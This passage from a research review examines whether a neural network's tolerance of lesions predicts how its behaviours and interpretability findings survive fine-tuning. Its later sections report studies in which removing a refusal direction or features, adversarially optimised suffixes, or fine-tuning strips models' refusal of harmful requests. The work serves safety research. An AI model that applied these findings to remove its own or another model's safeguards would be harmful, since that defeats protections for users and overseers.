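In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same kind of toy model and found that adversarial training reduced superposition by making the model drop features. In one experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the weak ones at all four levels of sparsity tested. This is unsurprising given the design, because an attack could easily overwhelm a weak feature. Weak features never exceeded 0.2, while the attacks were scaled to the size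 of the whole input and had a size of about 1 even when features were rarest.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training could also increase the number of effective features in real classifiers. The number rose to as much as double on tasks with two classes but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Among single-layer networks, those with 8 hidden units lost features, while wider ones with 512 gained them, even on tasks with ten classes.

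These results are compatible if networks drop features only when they are short of capacity. The toy models always had to fit 100 features into 20 units, so they resemble the narrow classifiers. A wide network with an easy task can become more robust by adding features instead. Superposition is therefore not a reliable guide to how easy a network is to attack, which is a separate question from how well it tolerates lesions.

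Another open question, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), is whether reducing the overlap between features at a fixed capacity makes a network more robust while preserving its performance. In the best-controlled experiment so far, researchers widened a network until every class could have its own direction, which changed the network's capacity as well as the overlap. A lesion study that widened a layer would have the same problem, because widening raises *n*/*k* and should improve the layer's tolerance to lesions even if nothing else changes.

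### Networks with most connections removed in training

Other networks are trained to keep their features separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

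Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons detected the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copied the type to the end of the text. The complete circuit had 12 parts and 9 connections.

The effect of a lesion depended on whether it fell inside or outside the circuit for a task. The model could still do the task when the researchers replaced every part outside the circuit with that part's average value, but removing only the circuit severely impaired performance. Ordinary dense models with the same overall quality of prediction had circuits about 16 times larger.

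This is close to the pattern expected when each neuron holds one feature, in which a lesion either destroys an ability or leaves it intact. But some redundancy remained in the circuit that counts nested brackets, where two attention layers wrote nearly the same signal to the same place. Zeroing the later layer's contribution raised the model's loss by 0.004, while replacing it with a rescaled version of the earlier layer's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. The later layer thus added little new information, but the network depended on the combined strength of the two signals.

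Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits may not reflect how the intact model computes its answers. A set of parts can perform a task in a way that the full network normally doesn't. This casts more doubt on what the circuits explain than on the damage caused by removing them.

Single weights also matter more in sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, zeroed one weight at a time in two sparse and two dense models. Zeroing a weight raised the loss by at least 0.0001 for many more of the non-zero weights in the sparse models than in the dense ones. A short description predicted when a weight would matter for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in the two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4%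 in the two dense ones.

The larger effects in sparse models may reflect proportionally larger lesions rather than less redundancy. If a model keeps only 2% of its weights, each remaining weight is 50 times as large a share of the total as it would be in the dense model. A fair comparison would remove the same fraction of non-zero weights from both kinds of model.

Random lesions can be misleading in sparse networks because they can miss the few neurons a prediction depends on. Korznikov and colleagues tested a model that limits active neurons rather than weights. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Zeroing the 11 neurons in the circuit for this prediction cut that probability to about a fifth, while zeroing 11 random neurons left it almost unchanged.

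But only 8 neurons per block are active at each position, and the prompt is ten words long. Assuming one position per word, 11 random neurons would include an active one no more than about one time in ten. The model tolerated the random lesion mainly because those neurons were inactive, so we can learn little about redundancy from this result.

### The missing measurement

No study seems to have measured both superposition and lesion tolerance in the same large model. Bereska and colleagues have applied their measure of superposition to Pythia-70M, a small language model, so the main obstacle is finding a fair comparison. That would require models of the same width and ability that differ in how much their features overlap. It would also require the same autoencoder settings throughout, because the estimated number of features depends on them.

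The language models that Liu and colleagues trained with and without dropout would be a reasonable place to start testing the account based on *n*/*k*. If dropout makes language models store fewer features with more copies of each, the models trained with it should have a lower effective number of features and tolerate larger random lesions. A difference in tolerance alone wouldn't show that superposition was the cause, since dropout could protect a network in other ways. But if the models trained with dropout had fewer effective features and were no more tolerant, that would count against the account.

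## Why might lesion tolerance predict survival under fine-tuning, and why might it not?

A lesion makes large changes to a few weights, while fine-tuning usually adjusts many weights slightly, in a direction set by the new data. To compare the two, we need one way to calculate the damage each does to an old behaviour.

### One formula for both kinds of change

Let *w* be the list of all the network's weights, Δ the list of changes to them, and *L* the loss on the old behaviour. For small changes,

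*L*(*w* + Δ) ≈ *L*(*w*) + *g*·Δ + ½ Δᵀ*H*Δ.

The gradient *g* is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The matrix *H* gives the curvature, or how quickly those slopes change as the weights move. Where the slope is zero, moving a distance *s* in a direction of curvature *λ* raises the loss by ½*λs*². If *λ* is close to zero, the direction is flat and the move barely changes the loss.

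Long training should leave little slope, because the algorithm could use any remaining slope to reduce the loss further. Watts, Li and colleagues therefore drop the gradient (slope) term when they apply the formula to language models in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). Dropping it isn't always safe. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) reports that slope accounted for 57% of the damage when a small image network forgot an old task slowly, although curvature accounted for 77% when it forgot quickly.

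### Random changes and directed changes

Suppose that Δ has length *r* and points in a random direction among *d* weights. Its squared length is then spread evenly on average, with *r*²/*d* in each direction. The slope term averages to zero, because a random change is as likely to go downhill as uphill. The average cost is therefore

*r*² × tr(*H*) / (2*d*),

where tr(*H*), the trace, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. A change aimed along the steepest direction costs ½*r*² times the largest curvature.

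Suppose a network has 1,000,000 weights, and its loss has curvature 100 in ten directions and zero in all others. The trace is 1,000, so a random weight change of length 1 raises the loss by 1,000/2,000,000 = 0.0005 on average. A change of the same length along one of those ten directions raises it by 50, which is 100,000 times as much. Even a change with only 1% of its squared length in those directions raises the loss by 0.5.

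A second network might have a curvature of 0.001 in every direction. Its trace is also 1,000, so random changes raise the loss as much as in the first network, but no change of length 1 can raise it by more than 0.0005. A test with random changes would give the same result for both networks, even though fine-tuning could ruin the first and can't harm the second.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, measured where real training falls between these extremes. They trained small networks on one task and then on another, and compared the curvature of the first task's loss along the resulting change in weights with the average curvature over all directions. This ratio, which they call alignment, averages 1 for random changes but was about 1,000 in their experiments. Nearly 10% of the change lay in the 0.06%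 of directions with the highest curvature. Random changes of the same length did negligible damage.

The alignment persisted when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text, so similar data can't fully explain it. Peng and colleagues trace it to the weight matrices, which after training pass on signals mainly along a few directions. The curvature of the old task and the gradients of the new one both depend on these matrices, which confines them to largely the same few directions. In networks without activation functions, alignment was lowest with a single layer, jumped with a second, and grew with further depth. Depth may therefore make a network more vulnerable to new training, even though deep residual networks tolerate the loss of a layer well.

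Larger models show a similar contrast. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in random directions and in the most harmful direction they could find. Random changes left test scores almost unchanged up to a certain distance, beyond which the models failed. They call this flat region a basin and found one for each ability they tested, including safety. In the most harmful direction, even the shortest step they tried destroyed every ability.

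Fine-tuning fell between the two. In Qwen2.5-7B, further training on data similar to the original behaved like a random change, while training on a different kind of instruction data caused damage sooner.

Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for changes in any direction, but it covers only tiny distances. If a model still scores 90% on average when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 is added to every weight, then after any change of length up to about 0.004, it will still score at least 50% on average with the same noise added. In a model with 7 billion weights, the noise itself has a length of about 250, so the model tolerates random changes about 65,000 times as long as the longest change the guarantee covers.

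### Where the formula fails for lesions

Even when the formula is accurate, a weight that tolerates removal may not tolerate fine-tuning. Removing a weight of size *w* and curvature *h* raises the loss by ½*hw*², while shifting it by *δ* raises the loss by ½*hδ*². For a weight of 10 with a curvature of 0.02, removal raises the loss by 1, but a shift of 0.1 raises it by only 0.0001. For a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100, either change raises the loss by 0.5. Removing the second weight therefore raises the loss less than removing the first, but shifting it by 0.1 raises the loss 5,000 times as much.

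The formula is also reliable only near the original weights, and removing a whole component can move the network far from them. It can fail badly, as it does for the four critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B.

The formula includes only the effects of single parts and pairs of parts. Under it, if removing each neuron alone does some harm, the increase in loss from removing all four can't exceed half the sum of the increases from removing each possible set of three. Removing any three raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 24.9, so removing all four should raise it to at most about 35. The actual perplexity was 1.6 million, so the difference must come from interactions among three or more neurons, which the formula omits.

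For fine-tuning, the error tends to go the other way. In a 60-million-parameter model, Watts and colleagues found that the formula usually predicted more damage than occurred, especially when fine-tuning used a high learning rate or followed very long pretraining.

### The case for prediction

If a network's loss changes little when its weights move in most directions, a modest lesion and modest fine-tuning should both do little damage. Watts and colleagues provide the best evidence that one property can protect against several kinds of change. They pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with either a standard method or sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights that still give a low loss when changed slightly.

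After fine-tuning on computer code, loss on the original kind of text rose by 0.5 in a standard 60-million-parameter model and by 0.1 in one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), although both learned the new data equally well. Adding random noise to the weights or quantising them to 4 bits also harmed the SAM models less.

Using SAM only for a late stage of training also helped a model with 1 billion parameters. It reduced the damage from quantisation by 40% and the damage from fine-tuning on three datasets by 22% to 35%, but it didn't help on a fourth dataset, about music. Before quantisation or fine-tuning, the model trained with SAM scored slightly lower on average than the standard one (42.9 compared with 43.2).

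Architecture and size were the same in each comparison, so training alone can make a model more or less resistant to later changes. But Watts and colleagues left pruning for future work. Noise and quantisation make small changes to many weights, so they resemble fine-tuning more than they resemble a lesion.

In a 127-million-parameter language model, Chen and colleagues likewise found that the training methods that best protected against random noise also best protected against fine-tuning. They argue that benign fine-tuning does no more damage than noise, because it is meant to improve the model. The alignment that Peng and colleagues measured makes this doubtful in general. A noise test could still rank models correctly if models with less average curvature also have less curvature in the directions fine-tuning takes.

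Duplicated functions are another reason to expect lesion tolerance to predict survival under fine-tuning. If a network has two copies of a function and either is enough, the function survives damage to only one copy, whether the damage comes from a lesion or from training.

### Training can change every copy

That argument can fail because gradients can change all the copies together. Suppose ten weights of 0.1 each carry the same signal and the output is their sum, 1. Removing one weight leaves 0.9 of the signal. But if the new data favour a lower output, gradient descent reduces all ten weights equally. Steps that reduce each weight by 0.01 erase the signal after ten steps, while a single weight of 1 would need 100 steps of that size. The Euclidean distance the weights move is also shorter, 0.32 instead of 1. In this example, the copies that protect the signal from lesions make it easier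 for fine-tuning to erase.

A backup that stays inactive on the new data would receive no gradient and could survive fine-tuning. But most of the apparent backups that Ahmad and colleagues tested already respond to the main signal in the intact network, so fine-tuning may be able to change them. Shared weights can also help an old behaviour. In the connectionist relearning experiments, for example, retraining on some items restored others. Whether shared weights help or harm depends on how well the changes required by the new data suit the old behaviour.

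*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of such interference. The researchers fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. To identify the important components, they estimated how much performance would change if a given connection carried values from a corrupted input.

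The layers that changed most during fine-tuning were often not the ones with the most important components. But in the three highlighted models, training on one task harmed another more when the two shared a larger number of important components. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance. Lesion-style measurements can therefore help predict which old abilities new training will harm, even though they are a poor guide to where the model will change most.

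### Super weights

The super weights that produce massive activations allow a direct test of whether weights that matter under a lesion also matter in training. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed two of them in OLMo-1B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951. In separate experiments, they trained only selected weights on four-choice science questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

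| Change to OLMo-1B | Weights removed or trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7% |
| Zero two super weights | 2 | 27.0% |
| Train only the largest weights | 100 | 25.3% |
| Train only the largest weights | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Train the largest weights and their neighbours | 36,864 | 25.6% |
| Train random weights at the exits of MLP blocks | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| Train with LoRA | 2.1 million | 66.9% |

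LoRA adds a small set of trainable parameters that together adjust whole weight matrices, here those of the attention blocks. Training only the largest weights failed, even though it lowered the training loss.

The same model could fail after losing two weights and still benefit from ordinary fine-tuning, so its worst targeted lesion is a poor predictor of whether it can be fine-tuned at all. But the fine-tuning scores cover only the task being trained, so they don't measure how well the model kept its other abilities.

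The experiment is weaker evidence about the critical weights. Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 weights, ranked by size, but tested the removal of only two weights in each OLMo model. In five other models, removing the two largest weights had no effect, so size is an unreliable sign of importance. The comparison with random weights also comes from a single run.

They attribute the failure to curvature, which for a single weight grows with the square of its input. An input ten times the usual size should give 100 times the curvature, so an ordinary training step would do far more harm. But when they measured curvature in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the median candidate super weight had 0.86 times the curvature of a random weight. The mean ratio was 2.48, well below the 25 to 100 that typical inputs in most layers would imply. A few candidates had very high curvature, but the explanation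 doesn't fit most of them.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

An older debate concerns edits to single facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which replaces a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. They chose the layer with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. The method then restores the original outputs of a few layers. If the right answer returns, those layers carry the fact.

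Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits worked best where tracing located each fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could recall. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well ROME's edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Zeroing the layers' outputs, which is a true lesion, predicted edit success no better than tracing did, and the correlation between the resulting damage and edit success was close to zero.

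ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time in every layer tested except the last, so success varied too little for tracing to explain much. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing also explained little with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, where success varied more. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so, so an edit to one layer can override information from others. They found this puzzling because earlier work had found that transformers don't tolerate having their layers swapped arbitrarily. The later finding that Llama 2 7B keeps much of its ability with ten middle layers shuffled makes their explanation more plausible. If it is right, fine-tuning could also override a behaviour without changing the parts that a lesion study identifies.

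Later work has partly revived the link between location and editing:

- *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues for a better choice of location. It distinguishes components that supply a fact from those that later extract it for the answer, and edits the former.
- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words. The layers that mattered most for recall matched the best layers to edit closely in one model, with a correlation of 0.98, but much less in another, at 0.33. These are comparisons between layers, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing could guide the edit of each individual fact.
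- *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the location of the Eiffel Tower at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the sentence. Such an unstable measurement would be a poor guide to editing even if each fact had a fixed location.

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned either the 800 components of Mistral-7B that mattered most for a task or 800 random ones. On arithmetic, both methods did better than fine-tuning the whole model, but training the important components was not substantially better than training the random ones.

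When the goal was to make a model forget biological knowledge, choosing important components worked slightly better than choosing random ones, with forgetting scores of 0.736 and 0.716. Chen and colleagues suggest that different components become important during training, especially in attention blocks, so measurements from the original model go out of date. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) raises the same concern about methods that choose before training which weights to protect and never update the choice.

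### What a real test would measure

A direct test needs many models that have the same architecture and perform almost equally well when intact, but were trained differently. Researchers would measure how much a chosen behaviour degrades in each model under random and targeted lesions, without retraining the model. They would then fine-tune intact copies on several new datasets, measure the same behaviour again, and compare models that had learned the new data equally well.

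Researchers would also need to record how far fine-tuning moved the weights, and apply random changes of the same length to other copies. This would separate the effects of distance and direction. Measuring the curvature of the loss, both on average and along the fine-tuning path, would show whether lesion tolerance adds any predictive information. If curvature alone predicts survival just as well, lesion tolerance is at most an indirect sign that the loss is flat around the trained weights. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) describes a way to estimate curvature in large language models.

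Watts and colleagues have already done much of this work. They ran more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning experiments, with measurements of noise, quantisation and, for some models, curvature. Lesioning the same models would show whether those that best survive fine-tuning also best tolerate lesions.

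## Do interpretability findings survive fine-tuning, and does redundancy help?

An explanation of a model's behaviour may no longer hold after fine-tuning, even if the behaviour survives. Interpretability researchers explain a behaviour by pointing to something inside the model, such as a few attention heads or a direction in activation space. They usually study one version of the model, which developers may then fine-tune.

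An interpretability finding can survive fine-tuning in three senses. The same components may still perform the same function, as when the three GPT-2 heads that supply the right name still supply it after fine-tuning. The same direction may still carry a feature, so that a probe trained on the original model also works on the fine-tuned one. Or the same explanation may still predict behaviour. For example, an experimenter could still use it to predict which heads to remove to make the model choose the wrong name.

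An interpretability finding can survive fine-tuning by one measure and fail by another. If a fine-tuned model still computes a direction but stops using it, a probe for that direction will still work, but an explanation based on it will no longer predict what the model does. If another attention head takes over the function of the original one, predictions about the original head will fail even though the model's answers stay the same.

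### Circuits keep their parts but change their connections

Early studies suggested that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model already has, as Tsatsos (2026) recounts in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. In 2023, Samyak Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on simple synthetic tasks made only a small addition to a model's existing abilities. In 2024, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how a model tracks which object has which property, and found that after fine-tuning the same components did the same job better.

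Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, point out that such studies often used tasks the model could already do. They instead fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and two other models on five kinds of mathematical problem that the models initially did badly. At each checkpoint, they extracted a circuit of the 5% of connections that mattered most. Between checkpoints, the share of connections that changed was two to three times the share of components that changed. Most of the new and deleted connections were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. On this evidence, a finding that a head matters for a task is more likely to survive than a finding about where that head sends its output.

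Researchers need a baseline for overlap before they can say whether a circuit has changed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared two methods of finding circuits on the same task and model, and their circuits overlapped by only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). One of the methods, EAP-IG, produced circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. Wang and colleagues also used EAP-IG. Because it tends to pick many of the same components whatever the task, their finding that most components stayed the same is weak evidence that the circuit did.

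*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) follows GPT-2's naming circuit through fine-tuning on the naming task. The existing mechanisms became stronger, and no new kind of mechanism appeared even with longer training. The heads that lower the correct name's score also became stronger, which the paper calls counterintuitive. These heads suppress what the name-mover heads copy, so stronger copying could increase their output even if their own weights stayed the same.

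### A probe can outlast a rotation

Tsatsos tested whether directions survive fine-tuning. He trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model. The other was a reasoning model distilled by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1. The probes' training prompts included harmless ones with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", so that the words alone would not identify a harmful request.

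Tsatsos measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one, which is 0.5 by chance. He also measured how far the safety direction, which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, had rotated. The table shows the results for the distilled models.

| Base model | Probe on base model | Same probe on successor | New probe on successor | Rotation |
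|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

A rotation of 35° need not make a probe much worse. Suppose the safe and unsafe activations form two round clouds of equal spread, with centres *d* spreads apart. A probe pointing from one centre to the other has an AUC of Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the probe is off by an angle *θ*, the separation along it falls to *d* cos *θ*. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a new probe reaches an AUC of 0.881, so a rotation of 34.9° should lower the old probe's AUC to 0.833.

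The old probe actually scored 0.875. In all four distilled models, it kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles predict. A probe reads only the component of an activation along its own weights, so changes at right angles to those weights don't affect its output. Part of the rotation was probably in those perpendicular directions. The rotation was also not specific to the safety direction, since 38 directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

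The probes' threshold between safe and unsafe, which doesn't affect the AUC, survived less well. On a second set of prompts that sound harmful but are benign, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. Tsatsos also didn't test whether the models use the direction to produce their answers, so the result only concerns what an observer can read from the activations.

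### Refusal found at another layer

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested whether a model's refusal direction affects its behaviour. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and it varies with the layer and the position in the text. They therefore searched for the layer and position where removing the direction best stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction also had to be able to make the model refuse harmless requests.

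Fine-tuning moved that place in every model they studied. In Llama 2 7B Chat, it was at layer 14 before fine-tuning, layer 13 after training on medical text, and layer 12 after training on legal or financial text. In Gemma 2 9B, it moved from layer 31 to layer 21 after medical training. After financial training, it stayed at layer 31 but moved to an earlier position in the prompt. The ten-layer move is harder to dismiss than a shift of one or two layers, which may mean little because the search selects one of many candidates based on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

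The original direction remained useful at the new layer. Chhabra and colleagues strengthened either the original or the new direction in the output weights of one layer of the medical Llama model, then attacked the model with suffixes that an algorithm had optimised to make it comply.

| Direction strengthened | Layer | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 31% |
| Original | new | 4% |
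| Original | original | 20% |
| New | new | 25% |
| New | original | 27% |

In this one model, the finding about the direction survived fine-tuning, but the finding about the layer did not. At the new layer, the refusal signal along each direction was about a quarter weaker than before fine-tuning. Almost all of that loss came from weaker input from earlier layers rather than from the layer's own weights, so comparing only the weights at that layer would have missed the cause.

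### The same features respond to different text

Researchers label the features of a sparse autoencoder by looking at the text that activates them. To test whether the labels still apply after fine-tuning, they keep the autoencoder fixed and feed it activations from the fine-tuned model. Training a new autoencoder would confuse the comparison, because two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts share only about 44% to 68% of their features (Delisle and Tan, 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*).

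In an early test in 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. An autoencoder trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, almost as much as one trained on the chat model itself (99.01%). But the same approach worked poorly for the first version of Gemma 2B.

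In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six pairs of base and chat models. The share of variation that the base autoencoders failed to reconstruct rose mostly because the text changed. It rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to conversations, and by another 2% to 3% when the chat model replaced the base model.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when the active features have changed. On 13% to 17% of tokens, the two models' activations differed substantially. The autoencoder still reconstructed these activations well, but the sets of active features overlapped by only 0.1 to 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features respond to different text.

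They then studied refusal in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, picking the 64 features in each that responded more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. Removing an approximate refusal direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing one built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%. The two models' prompts had different formats, which may account for some of the difference between the lists. Still, someone relying on the base model's list would have missed most of the features involved in refusal.

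In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) tracked the change during training by fine-tuning separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and passing their activations through fixed autoencoders from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned values at the end of training for the largest autoencoders, which have 262,144 features.

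| Task | Training examples | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematical word problems | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Cosine similarity can understate the change in the activations, which seems small, and overstate the change in the features, which seems large. A few very large values can dominate the cosine between activations. For example, the vectors (100, 3, 0) and (100, 0, 3) have a cosine above 0.999, although only their first entries match. The cosine between features can exaggerate a small change because these autoencoders set any feature below a threshold to zero. If the threshold is 1, a feature that drops from 1.05 to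 0.95 is set to zero.

The amount of drift is also a poor guide to whether anything stopped working. Tonmoy (*Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, 2026) fine-tuned a text-search model with two objectives that changed its representations by about the same measured amount. One objective left search quality intact, while the other lowered it by 10.2 and 12.7 percentage points on two tests. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a Gemma model repeatedly retrained on its own output. An autoencoder's reconstructions drifted strongly, but tests of whether individual features still identified or controlled a concept gave mixed results.

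### How massive activations distort autoencoders

Massive activations can make an autoencoder's findings unreliable even before fine-tuning. Delisle and Tan found that 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers of ten language models lay along a single direction, which they trace to these activations. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction well scores very well even if it misses much of the other variation. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of all variation but left 33% of the variation outside that direction unexplained.

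The dominant direction also distorts which features seem important. Suppose the autoencoder must reproduce the vector (10, 0). It can use one feature, (1, 0), at strength 10, or two features, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 8.33, because their second coordinates cancel. Many autoencoders are not trained to favor the first solution, so each training run may find a different one.

Removing one feature of the pair leaves (5, 6.67) or (5, −6.67). The lesion deletes half the signal and creates a large false value in the second coordinate, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing. Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important feature that lay outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in four models.

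In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second training run of the autoencoder. So if a researcher trains a new autoencoder after fine-tuning and finds different important features, fine-tuning may not be the cause. The same problem affects crosscoders, autoencoders trained jointly on two sets of activations, which researchers use to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. In Delisle and Tan's crosscoders for Pythia-1.4B, only 3% to 4% of the top 50 features recurred. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* relies partly on crosscoders for its conclusion that fine-tuning repurposes shared features and suppresses others.

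Setting the dominant direction aside before training raised that figure to between 83% and 93%, so the problem can be fixed. Its severity also varies between models. In two Gemma 2 models, 87% and 92% of the top features recurred without correction. In the Gemma Scope 2 collection that Chopra used, the error outside the dominant direction was typically about twice the reported error, a much smaller distortion than in Qwen.

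### When a backup takes over

Redundancy can preserve a behaviour through fine-tuning while making the earlier description of its circuit wrong. Suppose heads A and B both copy the right name, and the model answers correctly as long as their contributions add up to 1. Before fine-tuning, A contributes 0.9 and B contributes 0.1. Any other split with the same total gives the same answer, so shifting some of the contribution from A to B doesn't change the loss. If the new training data change what A does, B can take over the copying without raising the loss.

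After fine-tuning shifts the contributions of A and B to 0.1 and 0.9, the model's answers are unchanged, but removing A now eliminates a tenth of the signal instead of nine tenths. Without B, fine-tuning could not have reduced A's contribution this much without causing errors that someone might notice.

Something like this may happen in GPT-2. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports that after three rounds of fine-tuning, head 10 in layer 10, which the original study of the circuit had listed as a backup, behaved like a name mover. The old description of that head no longer fitted, but the head had not completely taken over, because the old name movers kept working.

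Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, provide evidence that redundancy makes findings about components less stable. They trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, using three methods. In Gemma-2-9B, two of the methods produced circuits in which the measured components had fairly similar effects. When they resampled the prompts and ranked the components again, the rankings correlated at only 0.45 and 0.39. The third method, which trained the model on written reasoning about whether a request was harmful, produced a circuit whose components differed more in their effects, and the rankings correlated at 0.93.

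When several components matter about equally, a small change can alter which one ranks first. Here the choice of prompts did so, and fine-tuning presumably could too, but Nguyen and colleagues did not fine-tune the models again to test this.

Redundancy may help a probe more. If a probe averages 100 neurons that carry the same feature, and fine-tuning shifts each by 0.5 up or down at random, the average typically shifts by only 0.05. A probe that reads one neuron is off by the full 0.5. Averaging doesn't reduce the error if all the neurons shift the same way, as they may when gradient descent changes every copy together.

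### The missing joint test

No study seems to have tested whether interpretability findings survive fine-tuning better in models that are more robust to lesions. The closest is *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026), which lesions circuits and follows them through retraining. The researchers trained ten copies of a small image classifier on different data, averaged their weights, and repeated the cycle 100 times. For each class of image, they looked for a small set of channels that was enough to recognise it.

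When the copies had very different data, the averaged model's circuits overlapped with theirs by about 0.55, compared with 0.85 when the data were evenly spread. The averaged model recognised no cats, yet its cat circuit alone labelled every cat correctly. That score counts only pictures of cats, so a circuit that labelled every picture a cat would also get 100%. New probes recovered much of the lost accuracy, as did retraining only the final layer, which is better evidence that the information survived.

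The experiment can't show whether lesion tolerance predicts survival, because tolerance hardly varied. Removing a class's circuit left accuracy at 0.1% or less for nine of the ten classes, including two that the intact model already got entirely wrong. Averaging weights also differs from ordinary fine-tuning.

The case that redundancy undermines findings about components therefore rests on one GPT-2 head, the unstable rankings in Gemma, and the argument about flat directions. These are enough to justify repeating the original lesion on a fine-tuned model before relying on an old circuit description, especially if the original model had backups for the lesioned component.

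## Do safety edits that tolerate lesions also survive fine-tuning?

Later fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, sometimes by accident. Targeted lesions can also undo it, because refusal in many models depends on a small share of the neurons or on a single direction in the activations. When Coalson and Hong (2026) removed one such direction from each of four models in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, the share of harmful requests that each model answered rose from 2.5% or less to between 60% and 92%.

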